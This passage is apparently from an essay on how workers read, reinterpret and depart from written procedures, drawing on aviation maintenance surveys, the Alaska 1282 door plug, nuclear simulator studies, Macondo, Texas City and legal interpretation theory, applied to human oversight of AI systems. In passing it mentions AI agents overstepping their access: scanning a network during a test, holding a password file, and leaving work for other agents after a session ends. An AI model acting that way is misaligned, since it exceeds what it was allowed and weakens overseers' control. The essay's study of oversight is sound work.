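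As in the hospitals, clearer wording would help only some of these people, such as a technician who reads the card and then guesses. If a technician knows a quicker way, the company would have to test it and either adopt it or explain what is wrong with it.

The share of technicians who departed from the procedure ranged from 30% at one company to 47% at another, but the differences were not statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues take this as a sign that technicians share a professional culture, whatever their employer does about safety. They may be right, but the survey had only 286 answers from four companies and could easily have missed a real difference. Senior managers at the company with the highest rate strongly emphasised discipline.

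In separate interviews, some technicians said their signature certified that the aircraft was airworthy, not that they had followed the prescribed steps. Managers believed a technician's job was to follow the procedures exactly, though they often admitted that production would be hugely delayed if everyone did. This is close to the disagreement Dekker describes about what procedures are for. The same signature therefore meant different things to a technician and a manager. A content reviewer who clicks "reviewed" could create the same confusion.

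Two of the four companies audited mainly documents and facilities, without watching any work, so their auditors were unlikely to notice the difference.

### Confusing manuals and deliberate shortcuts

A larger Australian survey asked about confusing manuals and deliberate shortcuts separately. *Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey*, by Hobbs and Williamson, reports on questionnaires that the country's air safety investigators distributed in September 1998. Of 4,600 questionnaires, 1,359 came back, nearly all from licensed maintenance engineers. One part listed 48 shortcuts and mistakes and asked how often people had done each one in the last year or so. The table shows some of the answers as percentages, leaving out the few people who said an item wasn't relevant to them.

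| What the mechanic had done | Never | Very rarely | Occasionally or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not referred to the manual or other approved documents on a familiar job | 8 | 18 | 73 |
| Been misled by confusing documentation | 6 | 26 | 67 |
| Done a job a better way than the one in the manual | 18 | 34 | 47 |
| Disconnected a part to make a job easier, without documenting it | 25 | 36 | 36 |
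| Skipped a required functional check or engine run for lack of time | 66 | 21 | 10 |
| Not referred to the manual or other approved documents on an unfamiliar job | 65 | 28 | 7 |
| Assembled something incorrectly because the documentation was unclear | 58 | 33 | 6 |

Most mechanics opened the manual only when they didn't know the job. This seems sensible as long as the procedure hasn't changed since they learned it. Mechanics who left the manual closed may still have followed the official steps from memory.

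Confusing documentation was a normal part of the work, but mechanics said it seldom led them to assemble something incorrectly. Of the 610 people who described a particular safety incident, 5% of those in airline maintenance and 4% of those elsewhere blamed the documents, compared with 21% and 23% who blamed pressure. Perhaps mechanics usually notice that they are confused and ask someone. Some may also have misread an instruction and never found out.

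Hobbs and Williamson found three groups of survey items that tended to go together. The first group was shortcuts, such as not consulting the manual or ignoring a minor defect. The second was misunderstandings, such as those caused by misleading documents or poor communication with colleagues. The third was memory lapses. A mechanic who took many shortcuts didn't necessarily find the documents confusing often, so a company has good reason to measure the two separately.

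Mechanics who had been involved in an airworthiness problem in the previous year reported more shortcuts than average, but average levels of memory lapses and mistakes. This doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the problems, since heavy time pressure, for instance, might lead to both. Frankness alone is a less convincing explanation, because unusually frank mechanics would probably have admitted to more memory lapses too.

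Many shortcuts were not secret. Sixty-nine percent of respondents thought it was sometimes necessary to "bend the rules" to get the job done. Only 38% believed their managers discouraged shortcuts, and the rest thought managers either tolerated them or didn't know about them.

### What mechanics can't or won't report

The Australian mechanics had to recall a whole year. Hobbs and Williamson designed the scale to collect general judgements rather than exact frequencies, so one mechanic could answer "occasionally" where another would answer "often" for the same frequency. McDonald and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking people about a task they had just finished. An AI company could do the same by asking monitors a few questions as they close an alert.

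Like the developers who used coding agents, technicians can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, even right after a task. Surveys therefore probably undercount reinterpretation more than they undercount deliberate shortcuts.

People may also hide what they know. McDonald and colleagues asked 622 staff at the same four companies what would happen to the technicians involved in several real incidents. Of these staff, 37% expected a disciplinary hearing, and at one company 51% expected the technician to lose their licence pending a hearing. Each incident had two versions with the same mistake, but only one ended with an aircraft in danger. Staff were more likely to expect a suspension or the loss of a licence in that version. In the Australian survey, 63% had at least once corrected a colleague's error without documenting it, to keep the colleague out of trouble. People who leave an error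 out of the records to protect a colleague may also not be fully open in a questionnaire. In addition, 71% of the Australian questionnaires were not returned, perhaps including those of the people with most to hide.

Shortcuts played a part in 16% of the incidents Australian airline mechanics described, and in 21% of the others. But like the incident reports from OpenAI, the surveys don't count the times when departing from procedure did no harm.

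Observation can supply some of that information. Flight Safety Foundation's *Mining Maintenance Data* describes a study by Marie Langer and Graham Braithwaite of Cranfield University at one British maintenance facility. They found errors in 86% of observations, largely because people hadn't complied with a procedure. Most errors had no consequences, but in 34% of observations, errors left something in an undesirable state, such as an area of the aircraft that nobody had checked for damage. One facility can't establish an industry-wide rate, but the figures suggest that departures from procedure are too common for their presence alone to explain an accident.

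### Whether a door plug was "opened" or "removed"

In a later paper, Hobbs (2004) cites a review of more than 3,000 maintenance error reports in which missing parts and incomplete installations were among the most common errors. The same kind of error nearly caused a disaster on 5 January 2024, when a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, an almost new Boeing 737-9, at about 14,830 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills a fuselage opening where some airlines have an exit door. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

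The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft. This was a manufacturing failure, so the surveys of maintenance mechanics don't describe the people involved. But the case shows how a routine word can make it unclear what a procedure requires.

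In September 2023, staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets next to the plug. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to replace them, but only Boeing staff could open the plug to give Spirit's workers access. They had to remove the four bolts to open it.

Boeing's instruction "Perform Part or Assembly Removal" required a removal record whenever someone disturbed an installation that the company had already accepted. The record would have listed the steps for restoring the plug and the signatures needed for each, including a final one from quality assurance.

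Boeing's instruction required a removal record for partly removing, loosening or disassembling a part, as well as for taking it off the aircraft. Opening the plug therefore required a removal record, even though in everyday English a person can open something without removing it.

Staff discussed the job in an online tracker for help requests, which was not part of the aircraft's official production record. On 17 September, someone wrote that access would include "opening/removing the mid exit door". A later entry that day read: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." The next morning, someone wrote that the "door is being opened by mechanic", but nobody created a removal record.

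A reader of these entries could have concluded that only "removal" required the record and that "opening" didn't. The word "door" may have added to the confusion, because anyone who pictured a door with a handle would have had no reason to think about bolts. A team leader told investigators that the door manager had asked him to open a "mid door", which he took to mean a door with a handle. When the manager explained that it was probably a plug, the team leader replied that this would need special tools.

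Soon after the accident, an anonymous online commenter blamed the difference between "opened" and "removed". According to View from the Wing's *Boeing Whistleblower*, the commenter alleged that someone had decided the door only needed to be "opened", and that no one created a removal record. The commenter added that Boeing should have created one in either case. In the version on jmason.ie (2024), the commenter paraphrases a tracker entry as a question about whether the door had to be "removed entirely, or just opened", which is a sharper contrast than in the entries the NTSB quotes.

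Michigan Public (2024) reported that the writer appeared to have access to Boeing's manufacturing records, and that Boeing declined to comment. The writer was right about the missing bolts. But the NTSB never learned who opened the plug or why there was no removal record. It interviewed 17 people from the production line, and none said they knew.

Some evidence weakens the theory that the word "opened" misled someone. The five door team members whom investigators interviewed had all created removal records before. The least experienced believed that removing any hardware generally required one. By that rule, removing the four bolts would have required a record whether people called the job an opening or a removal. Boeing also found 62 earlier occasions on which staff had opened or removed a plug and created the record. But it found them by searching its records, where an undocumented opening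 wouldn't have appeared.

An AI company could create a similar problem by requiring staff to file a record before they "remove" a safeguard. An engineer who switches off a monitor for an hour to run a test might think of this as pausing it, and file nothing. If nobody switches it back on, staff will have no record that it is off.

### An instruction that grew longer with each correction

The NTSB found that Boeing's instruction "lacked clarity, conciseness, and ease of use". It ran to more than 50 pages, linked to several other instructions, and gave more exceptions than guidance on when staff needed a record. The NTSB reasoned that people who struggle with a cumbersome document are more likely to conclude wrongly that they don't need a record.

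This is plausible, but the investigators couldn't show that it happened here, because they didn't know whether the person who opened the plug had looked at the instruction. The finding also describes a different problem from a rule with two reasonable readings, because the instruction did settle the case, but a worker had to read a great deal of text to find that out.

Boeing had known about the problem for years. It substantively revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. A vice president told investigators that when Boeing found people weren't following the instruction, the company tried to clarify it or add information, which made it increasingly complex. Between 2020 and 2023, Boeing also sent staff 12 alerts about the instruction, seven of them about the documents they needed when removing parts, but staff kept removing parts without the required records.

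### The other causes

The NTSB attributed the accident to more than wording. It found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process consistently. It named ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, as a contributing factor.

The door team's training was mostly informal and focused on routine jobs, and opening a plug was rare. The only team member with experience of it was on leave both days. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. The next day, a quality inspector checked that the paperwork was complete and signed off the rivet work without looking at the aircraft. There was no removal record, so the paperwork did not show that anyone had taken out the bolts.

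A clearer instruction might have prevented the accident by leading someone to create that record, which would have required an inspection of the plug. But Board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time could have caught this type of error even with proper documentation.

Boeing revised the instruction in June 2024, added training, and changed its software so that only people who had completed the training could start a removal record. The software change should improve the records, but it could also tempt an untrained worker to do a removal without one when no trained colleague is available. According to KSL's *Boeing details production issues at 737 MAX 9 mid-air emergency hearing*, Boeing also began marking each plug on arrival at the factory with a large "Do not open" sign, which uses the same verb that workers were using.

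Boeing and Spirit also designed a change to the plug. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting it to new aircraft sometime in 2026. Cords would keep the bolts hanging in view after someone removed them, and two extra devices would hold the plug in place even without the bolts. Workers couldn't install the cabin wall panels over the plug until they had engaged those devices, whether or not anyone had read the instruction.

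## Simulator studies and accident inquiries in process plants

A training simulator lets researchers give many crews the same emergency and record what they say as they deal with it, whereas the NTSB could interview Boeing's workers only months after someone had opened the door plug. Researchers ran such simulations for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with crews from two American nuclear plants. Like AI overseers, the crews watch a system through its instruments and decide when to intervene. But they work in teams, with highly detailed procedures and regular emergency training, so they probably cope with gaps in procedures better than most AI overseers would.

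### Emergencies that the procedures didn't fit

When an emergency shuts down a reactor, operators must follow written procedures step by step. These specify which readings to check, how to interpret them and which controls to use. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested the view that operators need only read the steps and carry them out. They designed emergencies that the procedures would not fully cover.

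Up to 11 crews from each plant faced two emergencies during their regular retraining. Some were working crews and others were made up of licensed administrative staff. The researchers analysed 38 sessions after excluding a few, for instance because too many of the crew knew what was coming. A typical crew had a supervising operator who read the procedure and gave directions, two operators at the controls, a shift supervisor who approved important actions, and a technical adviser. The researchers filmed the sessions and noted whenever a crew did something the current step didn't call for.

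In one simulated emergency, coolant leaked from the reactor's high-pressure system into a low-pressure one. The early alarms resembled those of a more ordinary leak, so the procedures sent crews to the instructions for that kind of leak. At the first plant, those instructions required crews to "identify and isolate" the leak but didn't explain how. The second plant had a procedure for the actual leak, but crews could move to it only if there was radiation in a neighbouring building when they reached a certain step. The researchers timed the radiation to appear later, and only one of nine crews met the condition.

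The crews had to locate the leak themselves, using gauges, plant diagrams and printed lists of alarms. At the first plant, eight of the 11 crews found a single plausible explanation for all the readings. Five crews had started with an implausible explanation, and three of them later replaced it. In all three, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had suggested the first one. At the second plant, a shift supervisor noticed that a tank had burst but never told the rest of the crew, who discovered the problem late and by accident.

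Ten of the 11 crews at the first plant considered closing a valve that might stop the leak, although the procedure did not include that step. Six closed it promptly. Four waited, three of them because they had no written instruction to close it.

Six crews split up, with some members continuing the procedure while the rest looked for the leak. They took an average of 33 minutes to reach the next important procedure, for cooling the plant. Ten crews that alternated between the two jobs took 52 minutes. The crews chose how to organise themselves, though, so the faster ones may simply have been better crews.

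### When a falling pressure counts as "stable"

One step in the leak procedure required crews to check whether the pressure in every steam generator was "stable or increasing". If it wasn't, they had to return to step 1. For 12 crews, six at each plant, the pressure was falling when they reached the check.

The step was meant to detect a ruptured steam generator, but these crews attributed the falling pressure to their own cooling of the plant. Nine of the 12 treated the pressure as stable and went on. One shift supervisor reasoned, "The definition of stable, are we controlling the decrease."

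The crews' training and a background document had taught them to count a fall in pressure as "stable" if they were causing it by cooling the plant, so they were improvising less than it sounds. Someone who had only the procedure would probably have gone back to step 1. A contractor who gets an AI company's alert procedure without the training behind it could read it in a similarly literal way.

Two procedures kept sending another crew back and forth. Its technical adviser worked out that if the crew left a pump off, the pressure would be falling at the crucial step and it could move on. An expert on the procedures later suggested that it would have been better to turn the pump on as instructed and then ignore the step that sent the crew back. Both solutions depart from the procedure, but the crew's proposal also arranges the pressure reading to pass a check. Operators who get used to doing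 this could eventually defeat a check that matters.

### Waiting for a number

In the other emergency, the plant lost the supply of water that carries heat away from the reactor. One step required crews to block the automatic trigger for safety injection, a system that pumps water into the reactor. According to a caution in the procedure, crews might have to start the injection by hand "if conditions degrade".

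Conditions degraded because the researchers had also made a relief valve leak. At the first plant, seven of the eight crews concluded that a steam bubble had formed in the reactor vessel. In one session, the water level in the vessel fell to 76%.

Roth and colleagues interpret the caution as permission for crews to use their own judgement, but most of the crews didn't see it that way. Six of the eight discussed injection or a more drastic procedure that includes it, but only one decided to go ahead. Afterwards, six crews said they had believed they couldn't act until the plant crossed a limit stated elsewhere in the procedures, such as a vessel level of 40%. Only four crews had read the caution aloud, and none mentioned it when discussing what to do. The sessions ended well before the level reached 40%, so it is unknown whether the crews would have waited that long.

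At the second plant, nine of ten crews read the caution aloud. Some thought conditions had degraded enough to consider injection once the level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, fell below 17%. So the same words led crews to look for different signs of trouble. The researchers suggest the phrase may need clarification.

The procedure set a standard, which many crews turned into a rule by borrowing a number from another page. This reinterpretation could easily go unnoticed, because a crew that waits for a limit appears disciplined. A person monitoring an AI system who is allowed to stop a test "if behaviour deteriorates" could likewise wait for a formal threshold that the drafter never meant to apply.

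The crews at the first plant had a legitimate reason to hesitate, since injection could have delayed the return of the lost water supply. But few of them discussed that trade-off, and most were looking for a line in the procedure that required them to act.

### Skipping a step for a good reason that turns out to be wrong

The crews at the second plant eventually restored the water supply. The procedures then returned them to an earlier set of instructions, which assumed a different arrangement of pipes and included a step to close the valves that were now supplying the water. All eight crews that got this far left the valves open. "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again," one supervising operator said. The procedures' background document covered this situation and called for judgement.

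The next difficult step told crews to start safety injection if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. The pressure was below that, but all seven crews that reached the step skipped it because they believed their own cooling of the plant had caused the drop. Five crews were right, but the other two also had a leak they hadn't found.

One of those two crews later started the injection when the plant met another criterion. The other still hadn't noticed the leak when the session ended, but unusually, everyone in that crew except the supervising operator knew the scenario and deliberately avoided explaining it.

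All seven crews had the same explanation, and it would have been hard to tell from their reasoning which of them had missed something. Some looked for evidence against their view before skipping the step. In one crew, the technical adviser checked pump seals, radiation monitors and the pressure in the containment building for signs of a leak. In another, the supervising operator agreed that injection would do no good but worried about getting into trouble "by the letter of the law".

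Dien (1998), in *Safety and application of procedures*, discusses how nuclear operators must both follow a procedure and know when it no longer applies. *Understanding Procedure Development in Nuclear Domain with Practice Theory* treats procedures as resources, much as Dekker does.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge two other interpretations of their results. These particular procedures may have been defective, in which case their writers should fill the gaps. Or the crews' extra work may have been unnecessary, because the procedures would eventually have led them to actions that protected the reactor's core. The study can't rule out the second possibility, because no crews had orders to follow the text literally. The researchers think that similar gaps will arise in other emergencies. This is plausible, but the sessions were designed to contain gaps, so they can't show how common such gaps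 are.

### What predicts departures in chemical and oil plants

Emergencies are rare, and most procedures in a plant cover ordinary jobs such as starting a machine or moving chemicals. For *The realities of procedure deviance*, Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 workers at one American site of a large chemical company and 13 administrators at several sites, asking both groups how often workers didn't use a procedure or didn't follow it exactly.

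The workers' estimates for themselves averaged 31%, and the administrators' estimates for the workers averaged 20%. Answers in both groups ranged from never to 90%, so the averages are rough. The three administrators who relied on internal error reports, which mostly capture departures that caused trouble, gave the lowest estimates, averaging 5%.

The two groups also disagreed about why workers departed from procedures. Five of the 13 administrators thought that some departures were unintentional, but no worker mentioned this. The workers may not have made such mistakes, or, like the mechanics, they may have missed some of their own misreadings. They mostly described deliberate changes to familiar jobs. For instance, a procedure for loading a railcar required an inspection at the bottom, then a climb to open the hatches, but one worker preferred to finish everything at ground level first.

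Almost half the workers said they departed from procedures more often on frequent tasks, and five said they did so less when a task was dangerous. Five described habits that a whole team shared. Some also said they had to depart from a procedure because it contained mistakes.

A larger survey, Hendricks and Peres's *Beyond human error* (2021), examined what predicts departures from procedures and whether they lead to accidents. It compared features of the workers with features of the procedures and the workplace. According to Mitchell's summary in *Worker safety goes beyond human error*, workers who rated their procedures as better departed from them less and had fewer incidents and near misses. Procedure quality predicted these outcomes better than any characteristic of the workers. Among the workers' characteristics, the best predictor of incidents was whether they found procedures useful.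 More experienced workers departed from procedures more often.

According to Mendoza and colleagues, the survey also found that workers who departed from procedures more had more incidents and near misses. This fits the survey of Australian mechanics, and the cause is just as uncertain, since a badly written procedure could lead to both departures and incidents. Workers who have just had an accident may also think less of the procedure they were using. Mitchell reports that the researchers want to test the findings with experiments and studies that follow workers over time.

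Another weakness of many earlier studies is that most recruited only from companies with programmes to improve their procedures, as Peres, Smith and Sasangohar point out in *Worker-centered investigation of issues with procedural systems*. Workers elsewhere may well have worse instructions and more reason to depart from them.

### The pressure test at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. A few hours earlier, the people on the rig had tested whether the well was sealed and decided that it was.

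The Deepwater Horizon crew used a negative pressure test to check the cement at the bottom of the well. In this test, workers reduce the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, close the well, and watch. If the cement is holding, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting this test. BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, had no internal procedure either.

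Each time the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe, it built up again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that oil or gas was getting in. But according to BP's supervisors, a member of the rig crew attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on the fluid below. They then ran the test on a second pipe, where nothing flowed for 30 minutes, and accepted that result. Nobody explained why one pipe showed 1,400 pounds and the other showed none when both led into the same well. Experts told the commission that the bladder effect was a fallacy.

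The commission concluded that the group began by believing the cement was sound and then looked for explanations that fitted that belief. A written procedure could have made this harder by stating that any unexplained pressure meant failure. Without one, the group decided what counted as a pass after seeing the result, just as OpenAI's staff had to decide on 27 June whether network scanning was an acceptable part of a hacking test.

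Engineers on shore could have challenged the interpretation, and they weren't under the same pressure to finish the job. But the commission found no policy, or at least none that the companies enforced, requiring people on the rig to call shore about a confusing result. So BP's supervisors on the rig had to recognise that they needed a second opinion, which is difficult for people who think they already have the answer.

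### Start-up instructions at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a tower that separated liquids by boiling them. They had a written procedure, but the tower overflowed and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The start-up instructions told operators to keep the liquid at about half of the level gauge's range. Operators regularly went higher, because too low a level could damage the furnace that heated the liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report examined 19 earlier start-ups and found abnormally high levels and pressures in most of them. The refinery hadn't investigated these start-ups as near misses. Managers also kept certifying the procedure as current, although it no longer described what operators did.

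An operator could therefore conclude from experience that the written level was too cautious and that a high one was safe. In a study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance". People gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. The Government of Alberta's *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules* uses the term "procedural drift" for departures from procedure that become normal, and stresses the influence of colleagues.

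Drift also makes it harder to distinguish violation from reinterpretation. The first operator who overfilled the tower presumably knew what the instructions required, but someone who learned the job years later by watching colleagues might sincerely have regarded the written level as a rough guide.

On the day of the explosion, operators added liquid to the tower for about three hours while the outlet valve stayed closed, partly because they had received conflicting instructions. The gauge covered only the bottom of the 170-foot tower. It was also badly calibrated and showed the level falling while the liquid rose to about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Operators normally filled the tower to near the top of the gauge's range, which left them little chance of seeing how much higher the liquid went.

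The day supervisor left that morning for a family emergency, and the refinery sent no experienced replacement. A supervisor who knew the unit might have noticed that liquid was going in and none was coming out. Managers could have challenged the practice earlier, since the records of previous start-ups showed it.

Sometimes managers build departures from procedure into the job. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour*, a chapter by the psychologist James Reason, describes the operators at Chernobyl as being in a double bind because they couldn't do their assigned task without violations. The plan itself included some of these, such as disconnecting the emergency cooling system. An operator who objected would have been challenging the plan and the people who approved it.

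### Why simulators and inquiries give different impressions

Adapting procedures can look like good operating practice in the simulator study and like a cause of deaths in accident reports. Much of the difference comes from how researchers and investigators choose their cases. Roth and colleagues created situations in which the procedures fitted badly, so crews had to adapt to do well. Inquiries, like the incident reports from OpenAI, start from cases that ended badly.

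Nazaruk (2020) notes in the trade magazine *Drilling Contractor* that oil and gas investigations often name "failed to follow procedure" as a root cause, which encourages companies to enforce procedures more strictly. But if chemical workers depart from their procedures in close to 31% of cases, a departure alone is as poor an explanation for an accident here as it is in aircraft maintenance. The Chemical Safety Board partly avoided this problem by examining the 19 earlier start-ups and finding that the practice was common and had usually ended without disaster. That history also helps to explain why operators trusted the practice.

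Simulator studies are also biased, because crews expect something to go wrong and risk only embarrassment if they make a mistake. The people on the Deepwater Horizon were finishing a well and expected the test to succeed. A crew that challenges an odd reading in training might not do so at the end of a long and expensive job.

Like the crew at Macondo, the two nuclear crews that missed a leak found an innocent explanation for an abnormal pressure and acted on it. Roth and colleagues, however, could also observe five crews that gave the same explanation and were correct. An AI company could make a similar comparison by giving several teams of monitors the same ambiguous alert, with a harmless cause in some sessions and a dangerous one in others. It could then count how many teams looked for evidence against their first explanation and check whether those teams were more likely to find the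 danger.

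## Legal theory on reading a rule by its words or by its purpose

If a nuclear procedure requires "stable" pressure and the pressure is falling, a crew that goes back to step 1 is reading the step by its words. A crew that continues, because the check is meant to detect a ruptured steam generator and nothing has ruptured, is reading it by its purpose. Lawyers have argued about this choice for centuries and have developed detailed reasons for both sides. Their arguments are about how people ought to read rules, so they aren't evidence of what overseers do. They are also mostly about judges, who hear both sides and can take months to decide, while an overseer may have ten minutes and nobody to argue the other side.

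### Vehicles in the park

The best-known version of the argument is an exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a "core of settled meaning", or people couldn't use it to communicate. Around the core is a "penumbra of debatable cases" that logic can't settle, so someone has to decide whether a toy car is a vehicle and take responsibility for the decision.

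Hart criticised judges who don't notice they are making a choice. Such a judge might define a vehicle everywhere by three features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power). In the park, that definition would ban a child's electric car and admit bicycles. The judge might feel bound by logic, despite having chosen the three features. The nuclear crews that waited for a limit from another page did something similar.

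Hart thought people should consider a rule's aims when deciding debatable cases, but didn't need to for cases in its core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) replied that even the core depends on purpose. A noisy car seems like an easy case only because we know, without thinking, that it must stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot. Fuller then asked about patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, or looks like one, but on its pedestal it would neither make noise nor endanger people on foot.

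Fuller also imagined a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law.

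In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) considers the station a better example than the truck, because someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger was certainly asleep. Schauer also points out that the examples count against part of Fuller's own theory. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule. The truck poses a problem only because "vehicle" already means something before anyone asks what the rule is for.

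Hart later accepted that a legal system could define a rule's core by its purpose instead of its wording. On Schauer's reading, Hart and Fuller still disagreed about whether law has to work this way, as Fuller believed, or only can. They may also have disagreed about what judges do in practice, which is a factual question like the one experimenters have since put to ordinary readers. Hart's later position is probably more useful to an AI company, because it means the company can choose a method of reading and explain it to its overseers.

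### Unclear words and clear words with bad results

Some terms are vague in almost every case. Schauer's examples include a Montana law that required drivers to go at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, without specifying a number. The word "serious" is similarly vague in an instruction to escalate serious cases.

Other terms are clear until something unexpected happens. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture", and J. L. Austin illustrated it with a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. AI systems may well produce such surprises. An instruction to "end the agent's session" seems precise but becomes unclear if the agent has left unfinished work on a message board for other agents to continue.

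In a third kind of case, the wording is clear but the result still seems wrong. Karim, the monitor who could pause one misbehaving agent only by freezing forty, knew what the procedure required but thought following it would do harm. A better definition, which would have helped with "serious", wouldn't have helped him. Drafters also can't define terms to cover events that nobody has imagined.

A word can also have a settled meaning within one group and a different one in another. Schauer mentions that umpires in baseball's American and National Leagues used to call strikes differently, although they worked from the same rulebook. An umpire who applied the other league's version would still have been wrong. If a company's security engineers and its researchers each have a settled meaning for "incident", both groups can apply the same procedure consistently and still disagree about which events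 it covers.

### What divides textualists from purposivists

In American law, the dispute is mainly about how judges should read statutes. Purposivists traditionally argue that Congress passes a law for a purpose, so judges should follow that purpose when the law's words conflict with it. Textualists answer that Congress enacted only the words, and that judges have a constitutional duty to apply them when they are clear. They also argue that asking how a reasonable person would understand a text is more objective than searching for the purpose of a legislature with hundreds of members.

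Nelson (2005), in *What Is Textualism?*, points out that no textualist wants to isolate a law's words from their context, and no critic of textualism thinks the words are unimportant. Manning (2006), in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, defends textualism but agrees that both sides use context, and that sophisticated purposivists also ask what a reasonable person would think. According to Manning, textualists prioritize semantic context, or evidence about how reasonable people use words, while purposivists prioritize policy context, or evidence about how reasonable people solve problems.

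Ruth, who had to decide whether an agent's access to a password file was "unauthorised", could have used semantic or policy context. For semantic context, she could have asked how security staff normally use the word and whether the procedure uses it elsewhere. If another step referred to access "outside the assigned task", she could have inferred that "unauthorised" meant something different. For policy context, she would have asked why the company wanted a pause. An agent that holds passwords it doesn't need can do damage whether or not it got past a barrier to get them, so this approach supports pausing it.

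Manning's main argument for textualism is that laws are often awkward compromises. One group of legislators wants a broad law and another a narrow one, and the exact wording records how far they agreed the law should go. A judge who extends the law to serve its overall purpose gives one group something it failed to win. If judges do this routinely, legislators can't rely on any wording to preserve a compromise.

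This argument applies to oversight procedures that are compromises. Suppose a company's safety team wants staff to pause a test as soon as an alert arrives, its researchers want an hour to investigate first, and they agree on 30 minutes. An engineer who always pauses after five minutes, because the rule's purpose is safety, overrides that agreement. The argument is much weaker if one person wrote the procedure without bargaining with anyone.

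Judges can also learn what a law means from the people who made it and those who use it. In his lecture *Statutes* (2012), Judge Katzmann argued that courts should pay more attention to how Congress works, how it signals what it means, and how government agencies interpret its laws. Overseers could also consult a procedure's drafting notes or ask the person who wrote it. The nuclear crews' background document helped them interpret their procedure in this way by explaining when a falling pressure counted as stable.

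Nelson's other difference is that textualists tend to prefer rules to standards. Their method of interpretation is more rule-like, and they are more likely to choose a rule-like reading when a law's meaning is unclear. A person with this preference might read "promptly" as "within ten minutes", even though the drafter chose a looser word.

Judges who agree on a method can still disagree on results. Nourse (2019) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's remark that "all" are now textualists, but observes that the Supreme Court's 2018 decisions were still divided. Nourse distinguishes "hard" textualists such as Antonin Scalia and Neil Gorsuch, who held that the text can answer every case, from more flexible ones such as Kagan and Stephen Breyer.

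### A clergyman and a catch of fish

In 1887, a New York church hired a clergyman from England. A federal law of 1885 prohibited helping a foreigner move to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and the government sued the church for the penalty. In *Holy Trinity Church v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court agreed that these words covered the contract but ruled for the church anyway. It reasoned that a law does not apply to a case that fits its words but falls outside its spirit and its makers' intention.

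The Court had several reasons for thinking that Congress didn't mean to keep out ministers. The law's title referred only to "labor", a word people rarely use for preaching. Congress had worried about employers bringing in cheap, unskilled workers. A Senate committee had written that it would have preferred the words "manual labor", but it didn't want to delay the bill and expected readers to understand "labor" that way. The Court also argued that the lawmakers of a religious nation could not have intended to punish a church for hiring a minister.

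Textualists have a good reply based on the law's list of exceptions. The list included actors, artists, lecturers and singers, who wouldn't have needed an exception if the law had covered only manual work, and it left out ministers. Scholars also disagree about whether the Court understood the legislative record correctly. According to Schauer, Adrian Vermeule challenged the Court's reading in 1998, and Carol Chomsky defended it in 2000. A judge who relies on purpose therefore needs to get the history right, which can be harder than reading the statute.

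*Yates v. United States* (2015) shows that judges can also disagree deeply about the words. In 2007, an officer inspecting a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico found 72 red grouper that seemed to be below the legal size. He told the captain, John Yates, to keep the fish separate and bring them to port, but Yates had the crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a law that sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress had passed the law in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditors had shredded documents.

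Yates won by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, concluded that "tangible object" here meant something people use to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive. She noted that the phrase follows "record" and "document", that the section's heading refers to records, and that one of the prohibited acts, making a false entry, is impossible with a fish. She also relied on the law's origin in financial fraud, and on the principle that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result for narrower reasons, based on the law's nouns, verbs and title.

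Kagan's dissent took "tangible object" in its everyday sense, which includes fish. It also argued that this reading fit the law's purpose, since Congress wanted to stop people from destroying evidence and hiding a body is at least as bad as burning a diary. Kagan thought the law was too broad and its penalties too high, but she didn't think judges could rewrite it for that reason.

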